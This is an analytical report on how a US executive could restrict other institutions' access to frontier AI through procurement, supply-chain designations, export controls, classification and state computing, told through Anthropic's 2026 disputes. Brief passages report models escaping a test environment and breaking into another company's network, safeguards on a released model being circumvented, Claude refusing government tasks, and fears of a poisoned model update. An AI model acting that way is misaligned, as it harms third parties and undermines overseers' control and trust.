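| Multiple Award Schedule | The GSA | Not for Claude, which they were to buy through their own contracts |
| OneGov deals | The GSA or the supplier | For the discount |
| USAi | The GSA | Probably not, since the GSA built it for agencies |
| OMB memoranda | OMB, and the agency officials who apply them | Not directly, but suppliers may build one product for all government customers |
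| The supplier and the cloud companies that host its models | The companies, or an executive that can give them orders | Yes |

An analyst who looks only at purchasing offices will miss the item in the last row, which matters even to a legislature with its own budget, contracts and security staff.

### Contract terms that work like regulation

An executive can change what a supplier sells without banning the supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract to buy AI. The clause still excludes illegal uses, but during a self-coup the incumbent's own lawyers would be telling officials what is lawful. Fujimori, for example, had a decree ready that gave legal form to the closing of Peru's Congress. A contract that names a forbidden use, such as mass surveillance of citizens, prohibits that use even if the government's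 lawyers call it lawful.

Anthropic relies on its national security customers to keep their word. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for these customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring cannot block anything. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Defense Department and could not directly see how the department used the model. Premise 1 of the relative-capability argument, that safeguards keep the best models from helping a usurper, is therefore weak for the customers who would worry defenders most.

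OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as firm as they sound, a supplier can keep some limits without losing the government's business. In an internal memo, as published by the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon "safety theater".

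Memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 sets neutrality rules for language models across the executive branch. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and work as neutral, nonpartisan tools. Suppliers must document their models and give users a way to report violations. Hickok welcomes the aims but doubts that anyone can enforce them, because language models reflect patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for establishing facts. The memorandum also lets suppliers evaluate themselves, and agencies need only amend existing contracts as far as is practicable.

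Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a complaint that Grok breaks the neutrality requirement. The complaint cited Grok's output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and output casting doubt on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to the dispute, but her example shows that a vague standard leaves the government a lot of room to choose whom to punish. If a president closed the legislature by decree and an official asked a government chatbot whether this was allowed, the accurate answer would be "no", but the White House might well call that answer partisan. The Energy Department has already made compliance with the neutrality requirement a condition of awards and payments. Its clause also binds subcontractors at every level, and a breach can end the contract.

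Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks that purchasing can go further still. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme under which AI developers may show the government their most capable models before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that purchasing can supply the compulsion anyway, and she describes three ways in which it could happen:

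- Congress could write the condition into a purchasing statute. It did this for disabled users' access to technology, and the federal standard then spread to private buyers.
- The president could have OMB and the purchasing regulations require it, as happened with neutrality.
- Individual agencies could simply favour bidders that take part, without any general rule.

The last is the hardest to see because the order itself never forces anyone to do anything. An agency might begin by giving bidders a better technical rating for taking part, which Tillipman calls a discriminator. Once most bidders take part, the agency can make it a minimum condition, or floor. FedRAMP developed similarly. It started as OMB guidance, became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to the government, and was then written into statute.

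Tillipman concedes that suppliers push back. For years they narrowed and delayed the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors, and the June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, down from 90 in a draft. The sums involved also suggest some limits to the government's leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found direct federal awards to Anthropic of about $200 million, while the company's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. A firm with that much revenue can afford to lose the government as a customer, but it may not be able to afford losing all the companies that work for the government. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That is a litigant's estimate of its own losses, but it explains why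 suppliers worry more about pressure on contractors than about a cancelled order.

Purchasing terms that do not bind Congress or the courts can still affect them, because suppliers often find it cheaper to maintain one product than two. A court that buys the government version of a model may get one that its developer adjusted to satisfy the White House.

### Two limits, and the order of 27 February

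Anthropic willingly supplied American intelligence and defence agencies. They had used Claude since 2024, and the company's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, keeping the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

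Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable and praised Claude's abilities, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The district court later pointed out that the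 first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a Truth Social post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

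Agencies obeyed within hours. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi and removed the company from the catalogue, saying that secure AI required "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed it, the Department of Homeland Security was setting up firewalls to block it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had told its teams to pause work that used it.

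Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's written case for the designation afterwards, in a four-page memo of 2 March. He argued that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party, which might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military decisions. In a later declaration, he said the company had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if the department called to ask for them in real time. He also cited a remark in which an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation.

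Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department and its cloud suppliers would first test any new version. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation. The government then dropped its claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

There was little evidence that Anthropic would do this, but the general worry is reasonable. Anyone who relies on an outside model has to trust whoever trains the next version, and a supplier able to refuse a president can also refuse a parliament.

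### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued the preliminary injunction that led the GSA to restore Claude. The order left the Defense Department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her full judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no hearing beforehand. She also struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. That statute covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert the department's national security systems, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone had written the justification. On 4 March,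 the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Anthropic argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products, but Lin ruled that it had not shown this. Her decision rests largely on the motive for the order and the lack of process, and she noted that agencies could still end their contracts lawfully. This matters to other institutions because an order to drop a supplier would be much harder to challenge if the president had not insulted the company first.

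On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. 4713, while it considered the challenge to it. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. That reasoning matters to defenders elsewhere because incumbents who attempt a self-coup often claim an emergency, as Fujimori did when he cited terrorism and Yoon did when he declared martial law.

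On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, ruling that the statute does not require malice. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to cover arranging, operating or controlling a system, so the supplier's reasons do not matter. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved the problems.

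Anthropic objects, with some merit, that this reading presumptively covers every government contractor, since any company that trains and updates a model controls it in this sense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) also warns that the government could now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The government could then exclude a supplier because of the safeguards meant to keep its model from helping a usurper.

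On 13 October, Anthropic filed a petition for rehearing that could go to the full court. The government opposed it on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to stop using Claude | All federal agencies | Lin ruled it retaliatory and granted permanent relief against agencies that carried it out |
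| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers of the Defense Department's national security systems | Struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Defense Department and contractors working for it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### What Congress and the courts lost

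Congress and the courts seem to have lost little more than a discount on Claude. Lin's judgment lists the bodies that cut off Claude after the president's order, from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and none of them is a congressional office or a court. The order was addressed to federal agencies, and legislative and judicial bodies could buy Claude at the ordinary price through their own contracts.

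Even the loss of the discount may have been brief or theoretical, since Congress and the judiciary still had to approve the offer. When the GSA restored Anthropic after the injunction, its statement did not mention the one-dollar deal, so it is unclear whether a court or committee could still have signed up.

The order did not cut off the legislators because the contracts were separate. In a country where parliament orders its software through a ministry's central purchasing office, the same order could have cut them off that afternoon. An analyst should therefore find out whose name is on the contract as well as who pays.

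Hegseth's announcement endangered the other branches more than the president's order did. Read literally, it barred any company that sold to the military from dealing with Anthropic at all. Some large cloud companies that offer AI models also sell to the military. If one had stopped offering Claude, a court or newspaper that used Claude through it would have lost access without being ordered to stop using it.

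The Justice Department later told the court that the measures were much narrower. Contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin called the broad version a secondary boycott and found that no statute authorised it. But more than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic to express doubts, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Companies that fear losing government work may drop a supplier before anyone has established what the order means.

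### What the order cost the executive

The executive took Claude away from its own staff. According to Axios, those affected included the Department of Health and Human Services; the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers; and NASA, which had just used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. An incumbent who cuts off a supplier across the whole government makes his own administration less capable, at least until it finds a replacement, which gives defenders some protection against this crudest method.

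The protection is weaker than it looks, because the executive can exempt the users it cares about most. The order gave the Defense Department six months to stop, while civilian agencies had to stop at once. In April, after the injunction, Anthropic announced a more capable model called Mythos. According to news reports cited in the judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started to use it. The department's designation under section 4713 was in force at the time. The executive also had many substitutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. A legislature with only one AI contract has no other supplier in place if it loses that one.

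Courts offer defenders only limited protection against a self-coup. Lin blocked most of the measures within 27 days, which is quick for litigation but too slow to stop a fast self-coup. The injunction also worked because the government complied with it for more than five months, but a leader in the middle of a self-coup has already decided to ignore the courts.

The ruling also depended on Anthropic's willingness to sue. If Anthropic had signed the contract that Michael thought was very close, the dispute might have ended without any ruling on what the government had done. Lin upheld the company's rights, and no customer in another branch of government was a party to the case, so a parliament that wants its own remedy needs a contract it can enforce itself.

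### Contractors between Congress and the White House

In November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the president used the government's purchasing power to restrict what federal contractors can give Congress. Executive Order 14438, signed on 20 November, requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must then follow instructions to withhold material that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from government work, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

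The White House argues that agencies cannot share sensitive information with contractors if it may end up with Congress, and that legislators have harassed private companies. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Tillipman calls the order clearly unconstitutional. Tillipman (2026) writes in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* that contractors must choose between a threat to their business now and contempt proceedings later. Nobody had tested the order in court when that article appeared.

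The order doesn't mention AI, but most of the leading American AI companies are federal contractors. Suppose a congressional committee asks one of them which models it supplies to the White House, and whether those are better than the ones Congress can buy. The company would have to report the question to the White House before deciding how to answer, and it might be told to withhold part of the reply. Congress could still compare its own tools with those on public sale, but it would have much more trouble finding out what the executive has that nobody else can buy.

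## Third step: trace security restrictions and state-owned computing

A legislature with its own AI contracts can still have a worse model than the president. The executive may get new models weeks before anyone else, keep their capabilities classified, or forbid a supplier to serve other customers. It may also run a model on government machines, where no outsider can see how officials use it. Most of these legal powers come from statutes that Congress wrote with other products in mind.

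### Who may see classified material

The president decides what counts as secret in the United States. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets the president, the vice president and officials they designate classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal appeals board could not second-guess the Navy's refusal to clear Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base. The justices based the power over secrets mainly on the president's role as commander in chief, but left room for Congress to legislate. Congress did so for nuclear weapons data in the Atomic Energy Act but has passed nothing similar for AI models.

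Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide a violation of the law. Since other executive officials enforce that rule, it would do little to restrain a president who classified his own preparations for a self-coup.

Members of Congress don't need clearances, but they depend on the executive to give them classified material, and officials can decide that a member has no need to know. Their staff do need clearances, and executive agencies investigate the applicants. These limits are a bigger handicap with AI than with most secrets, because a senator can understand a summary of a troop movement but needs somebody else to test a claim about what a model can do.

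The National Security Act requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may report a covert action to only eight legislators: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. They usually cannot bring staff. The Act also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, so a president could not lawfully hide a self-coup this way, but if one did, only those eight legislators would be in a position to notice.

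A legislator who does find out can say so in public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him and his aide from prosecution for what they did at the hearing.

Federal judges don't need clearances either, but their clerks do, and a security officer from the Justice Department helps the court handle classified documents. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 gives judges some leverage, because they can dismiss the charges if prosecutors withhold classified evidence that the defendant needs. Judges don't have this leverage in civil suits against the government, where there are no charges to dismiss.

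### State secrets in court

In civil cases the government can invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The court then decides whether the circumstances justify the claim, if possible without seeing the secret.

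A successful state secrets claim can end a whole case. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a private company, accusing it of helping the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. The government intervened, and a federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already described it. Press reports about a secret AI model might therefore be no substitute for evidence from the government.

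Secrecy can also leave suppliers without a legal remedy. After the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft in 1991, the contractors argued that the Navy had withheld knowledge they needed to build the plane. Secrecy kept the courts from deciding whether this was true, so in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had been before they sued. An AI company in a dispute over a classified contract could face the same outcome. Anthropic's lawsuits over its supply-chain-risk designations produced a long public record partly because most of the facts were unclassified.

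A legislature that sued for access to a better model would also have to show what that model can do, and the executive may have classified that information.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Spies could use a published account of which cyberattacks a model can carry out to decide which model to steal, and developers could train their models to do well on a published test. But the secrecy also prevents the defenders from finding out how far behind they are.

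### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other executive officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define the term.

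Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government *pre-release access* (use of a model before the developer sells or publishes it), and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves after the government's 30 days. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to the partners on 31 March and to everyone else on 30 May. A court that buys its AI on the open market would get the model 90 days after the executive did.

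A month's head start makes sense for security because a model that finds unknown software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and agencies and power companies need time to repair their systems before criminals can use it. The order also subjects government access during the 30 days to agreed limits on use and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that the scheme is too weak, because developers can decline to take part and a month may be too short to find the risks.

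The order does not name Congress or the federal courts among the institutions it is meant to help. It directs officials to make it easier, where appropriate, for executive departments and agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure to get covered models, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials could still name Congress or a court as a trusted partner. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an institution left out could not use it to sue for access.

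Three days later the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, for the national security agencies. The memorandum, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The legislature and the judiciary received no equivalent instruction or offer.

### The framework that nobody published

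Officials finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials, rather than one office, will review the models. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly final. During the review, developers must keep a model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

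In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the tech reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) takes that last condition to mean the developer's own staff. If this reading is correct, officials could use a nearly finished model for up to a month while most of the company's engineers could not. Forethought's researchers had warned about this kind of exclusive access, though they expected it to involve much stronger AI. The logs offer some protection, since investigators could later use them to establish who did what, if they can obtain them.

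The framework leaves out open-weight models, and according to Axios it explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Nolan reports that open-weight developers fear losing customers to models that look government-approved. But the exemption helps a parliament, which can download such a model without anyone deciding whether the parliament is a trusted partner.

Under the order, the benchmark is classified, but the framework apparently is not. In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), El-Mallawany writes that the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework is unclassified but refused to disclose its contents, participants or legal basis. She works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism in the United States, and on 7 August she asked four executive offices for records on these matters. Protect Democracy's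 *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched on 14 July to coordinate repairs to software flaws. By 1 September none of the four offices had produced a record and two had not acknowledged the request, so Protect Democracy went to court.

El-Mallawany was arguing for the plaintiff, but even setting her arguments aside, outsiders would have to see the list of trusted partners to know whether Congress is on it. Officials could keep the framework from outsiders by declining to publish it, without having to classify it.

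### The eighteen days in June

The fight over Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, had begun in April. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for wide release and gave it to about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). When the company proposed adding roughly 70 more, administration officials objected on security grounds. According to one source in a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Futurism, the added organisations would also have used computing capacity that the government wanted for itself. A shortage of compute can thus be a reason to keep other users off a model.

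In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was closely related to Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards, which passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was for selected organisations.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told someone in the administration that his company had found ways around Fable's safeguards, according to a discussion on the podcast ChinaTalk.

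At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

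On **Saturday 13 June**, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Between 18 and 23 June, House members from both parties reportedly wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the order's legal and technical basis. On 23 June, the company Legion LegalTech sued the United States in federal court in Washington.

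On **Friday 26 June**, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter did not mention Fable 5. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI expected to release GPT-5.6 more widely in the following weeks.

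**Tuesday 30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early June to 12 June | Any customer | Organisations Anthropic selected |
| 12 to 26 June | No customer | No customer |
| 26 to 30 June | No customer | More than 100 institutions the government approved |
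| From 1 July | Any customer | Organisations Anthropic selected, with the government involved |

A rule about foreigners thus took a model away from every American who used it, including any court clerk, reporter or congressional aide, without having to name them. The harm was small because they could switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. In a country with only one frontier supplier, a similar order would leave people resisting a self-coup with only open-weight models.

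The government's concern was serious, because Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous to distribute freely, and a way around Fable's safeguards might have given hackers some of the same abilities. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, which makes fears about such models harder to dismiss. But Anthropic said the reported technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. The government published no evidence, so outsiders have no good way to decide who was right.

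### The law behind the order

The Commerce Department regulates exports of goods and software with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials regularly send such letters about computer chips for China, and do not publish them. The Anthropic directive was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

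A Harvard Law Review essay describes the department's legal citations as odd. The department relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but did not explain how the models served such users. It also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for an exemption for widely distributed software. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is less critical, and in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) he calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

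No court ruled on the order before the department withdrew it. A challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, including the kind of free speech claim that Anthropic won in California. But a company that cannot see the government's evidence will find it hard to prove a bad motive.

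Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to DW. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In a post on X, he said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A company that has made such promises may hesitate to sell a new model to customers the White House dislikes, even if no official asks it not to.

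### Who the trusted partners were

The letter of 26 June listed the approved organisations in an annex, which the department did not publish. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes them as more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". According to GovCon Wire, the department did not say how it had chosen them.

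Around 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had been using Mythos earlier that month through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity work. So such companies may well have been on the government's list, but nobody has confirmed it.

None of these accounts names a court or a legislative body. The annex could still include one, since journalists sometimes use "government agencies" loosely, but that is unlikely given officials' stated purpose of finding organisations that protect networks and infrastructure. Courts and parliaments run networks that attackers want to enter, but few people would think of them as cyber defenders.

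For at least four days, executive agencies on the list could use a model that was closed to nearly everyone else. Mythos is mostly a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws, so it could help an intruder get into the legislature's computers, though it would not have helped a legislator draft a resolution. An institution without it would also find its own weaknesses later than an agency that had it. The analyst should ask who tests the security of the legislature's and courts' networks, and whether they have access to the restricted models.

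### Questions from the Senate, and a request about Britain

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials. The letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published, accepts that the administration may have had real security concerns. The senators wanted to know:

- what standards and legal authorities the administration uses to restrict a model, and which officials decide;
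- whether independent experts can take part in the testing;
- how a company can see the case against it, answer it and appeal;
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and when they will lift a restriction;
- what authority they rely on when they ask a company to change a model, and how they record such requests;
- how they will avoid cutting off American and allied users, and whether the restrictions push customers toward Chinese models.

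The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 1 September, just before the deadline, El-Mallawany was still describing the system as operating without congressional oversight. Even in a full reply, the most useful facts could be in the annex, which the public and most staff could not read.

Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the eight members of Congress a president must tell about the most sensitive covert actions. If he had to ask in a public letter which officials decide and under what law, a member of the judiciary committee or a judge probably knew even less.

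The senators wrote about competition with China, companies and allies, but in their nine questions they did not ask whether Congress or the courts can get the models that the executive is testing. A legislature worried about self-coups would need to add that question.

Foreign institutions could in principle tell defenders what a new model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many American models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Later in 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised by Mint. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

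Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee about this but added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to Britain's ability to assess models. But if the US tests had no deadline, the delay could become a refusal, and the British parliament would lose its best independent source of information on models that its own government may be using.

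### Who owns the computers

A government that runs AI on its own machines does not depend on a supplier's service, but most governments own too few machines for this to matter much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The shift toward company ownership is clear, but the exact shares are uncertain because the data cover only a small part of the world's AI chips.

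The US government's largest computers belong to the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories. One of them, Lawrence Livermore, uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan has about 44,000 processors suited to AI. By comparison, the company xAI had 200,000 AI chips in one cluster in Memphis by March 2025.

President Trump launched the *Genesis Mission* by executive order in November 2025 to narrow this gap for scientific research. It directs the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. A month earlier, the department had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. The purposes are scientific, and Congress controls the department's budget. But the executive branch manages the platform, so an analyst should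 find out whether anyone outside that branch could tell if officials diverted part of the capacity to other work.

In other countries the state has a larger role:

- **Saudi Arabia.** The state's investment fund set up Humain, the main national AI company, in 2025. The crown prince chairs both.
- **United Arab Emirates.** G42, the company behind the largest AI data centre project in the country, is chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser.
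- **China.** Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance own much of the compute, but state-owned telecom operators run large data centres, and regulators have told companies which foreign chips not to buy.
- **India.** Private firms own the chips in the government's IndiaAI programme, about 38,000 by late 2025. The government subsidises the price and decides which start-ups and researchers qualify.

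Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates has a legislature that could stop its ruler, so they illustrate state control of compute rather than the danger of a self-coup. Both buy most of their advanced chips from American companies and need US export licences, so the US government has some control over what they can build. India is a more useful comparison for a democracy. An Indian university that used subsidised chips to study election manipulation would depend on a ministry for those chips.

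### Taking over private capacity in an emergency

A government that owns few chips may have the power to commandeer those owned by companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Congress has some control over these powers because it has to renew most of the Act periodically.

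A priority order applied to a cloud company would put the government's computing jobs first. A newspaper or court using the same data centre might find its AI slow or unavailable, even without a ban. Such an order is easy to justify on security grounds, because hospitals and the armed forces should come first in a war or a large cyberattack. A president attempting a self-coup would probably claim a similar emergency.

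It is unsettled whether the Act can force a developer to supply something it does not sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so no court had to decide. President Biden had used it more mildly in 2023, when he issued an order that relied on its information-gathering powers to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. Trump later revoked that order.

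Presidents cannot simply seize companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him any. Truman returned the mills, but the ruling came 55 days after the seizure, and the government had held them for most of that time.

Other statutes are vaguer. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of wire communications after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and no court has decided whether it applies to data centres.

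### Chips without a model, and chips with one

State-owned compute is of little use to a president without a good model to run on it. To train one, a government would need a very large cluster and the researchers, data and engineering experience that a few companies have built up over years. It could run an open-weight model, but the defenders can download the same one. To have a better model than theirs, it has to obtain a leading model's parameters from the developer by contract, compulsion or theft.

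Some contracts already provide this. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The scientists have good reason to want a local copy because they cannot send weapons data to a company's servers.

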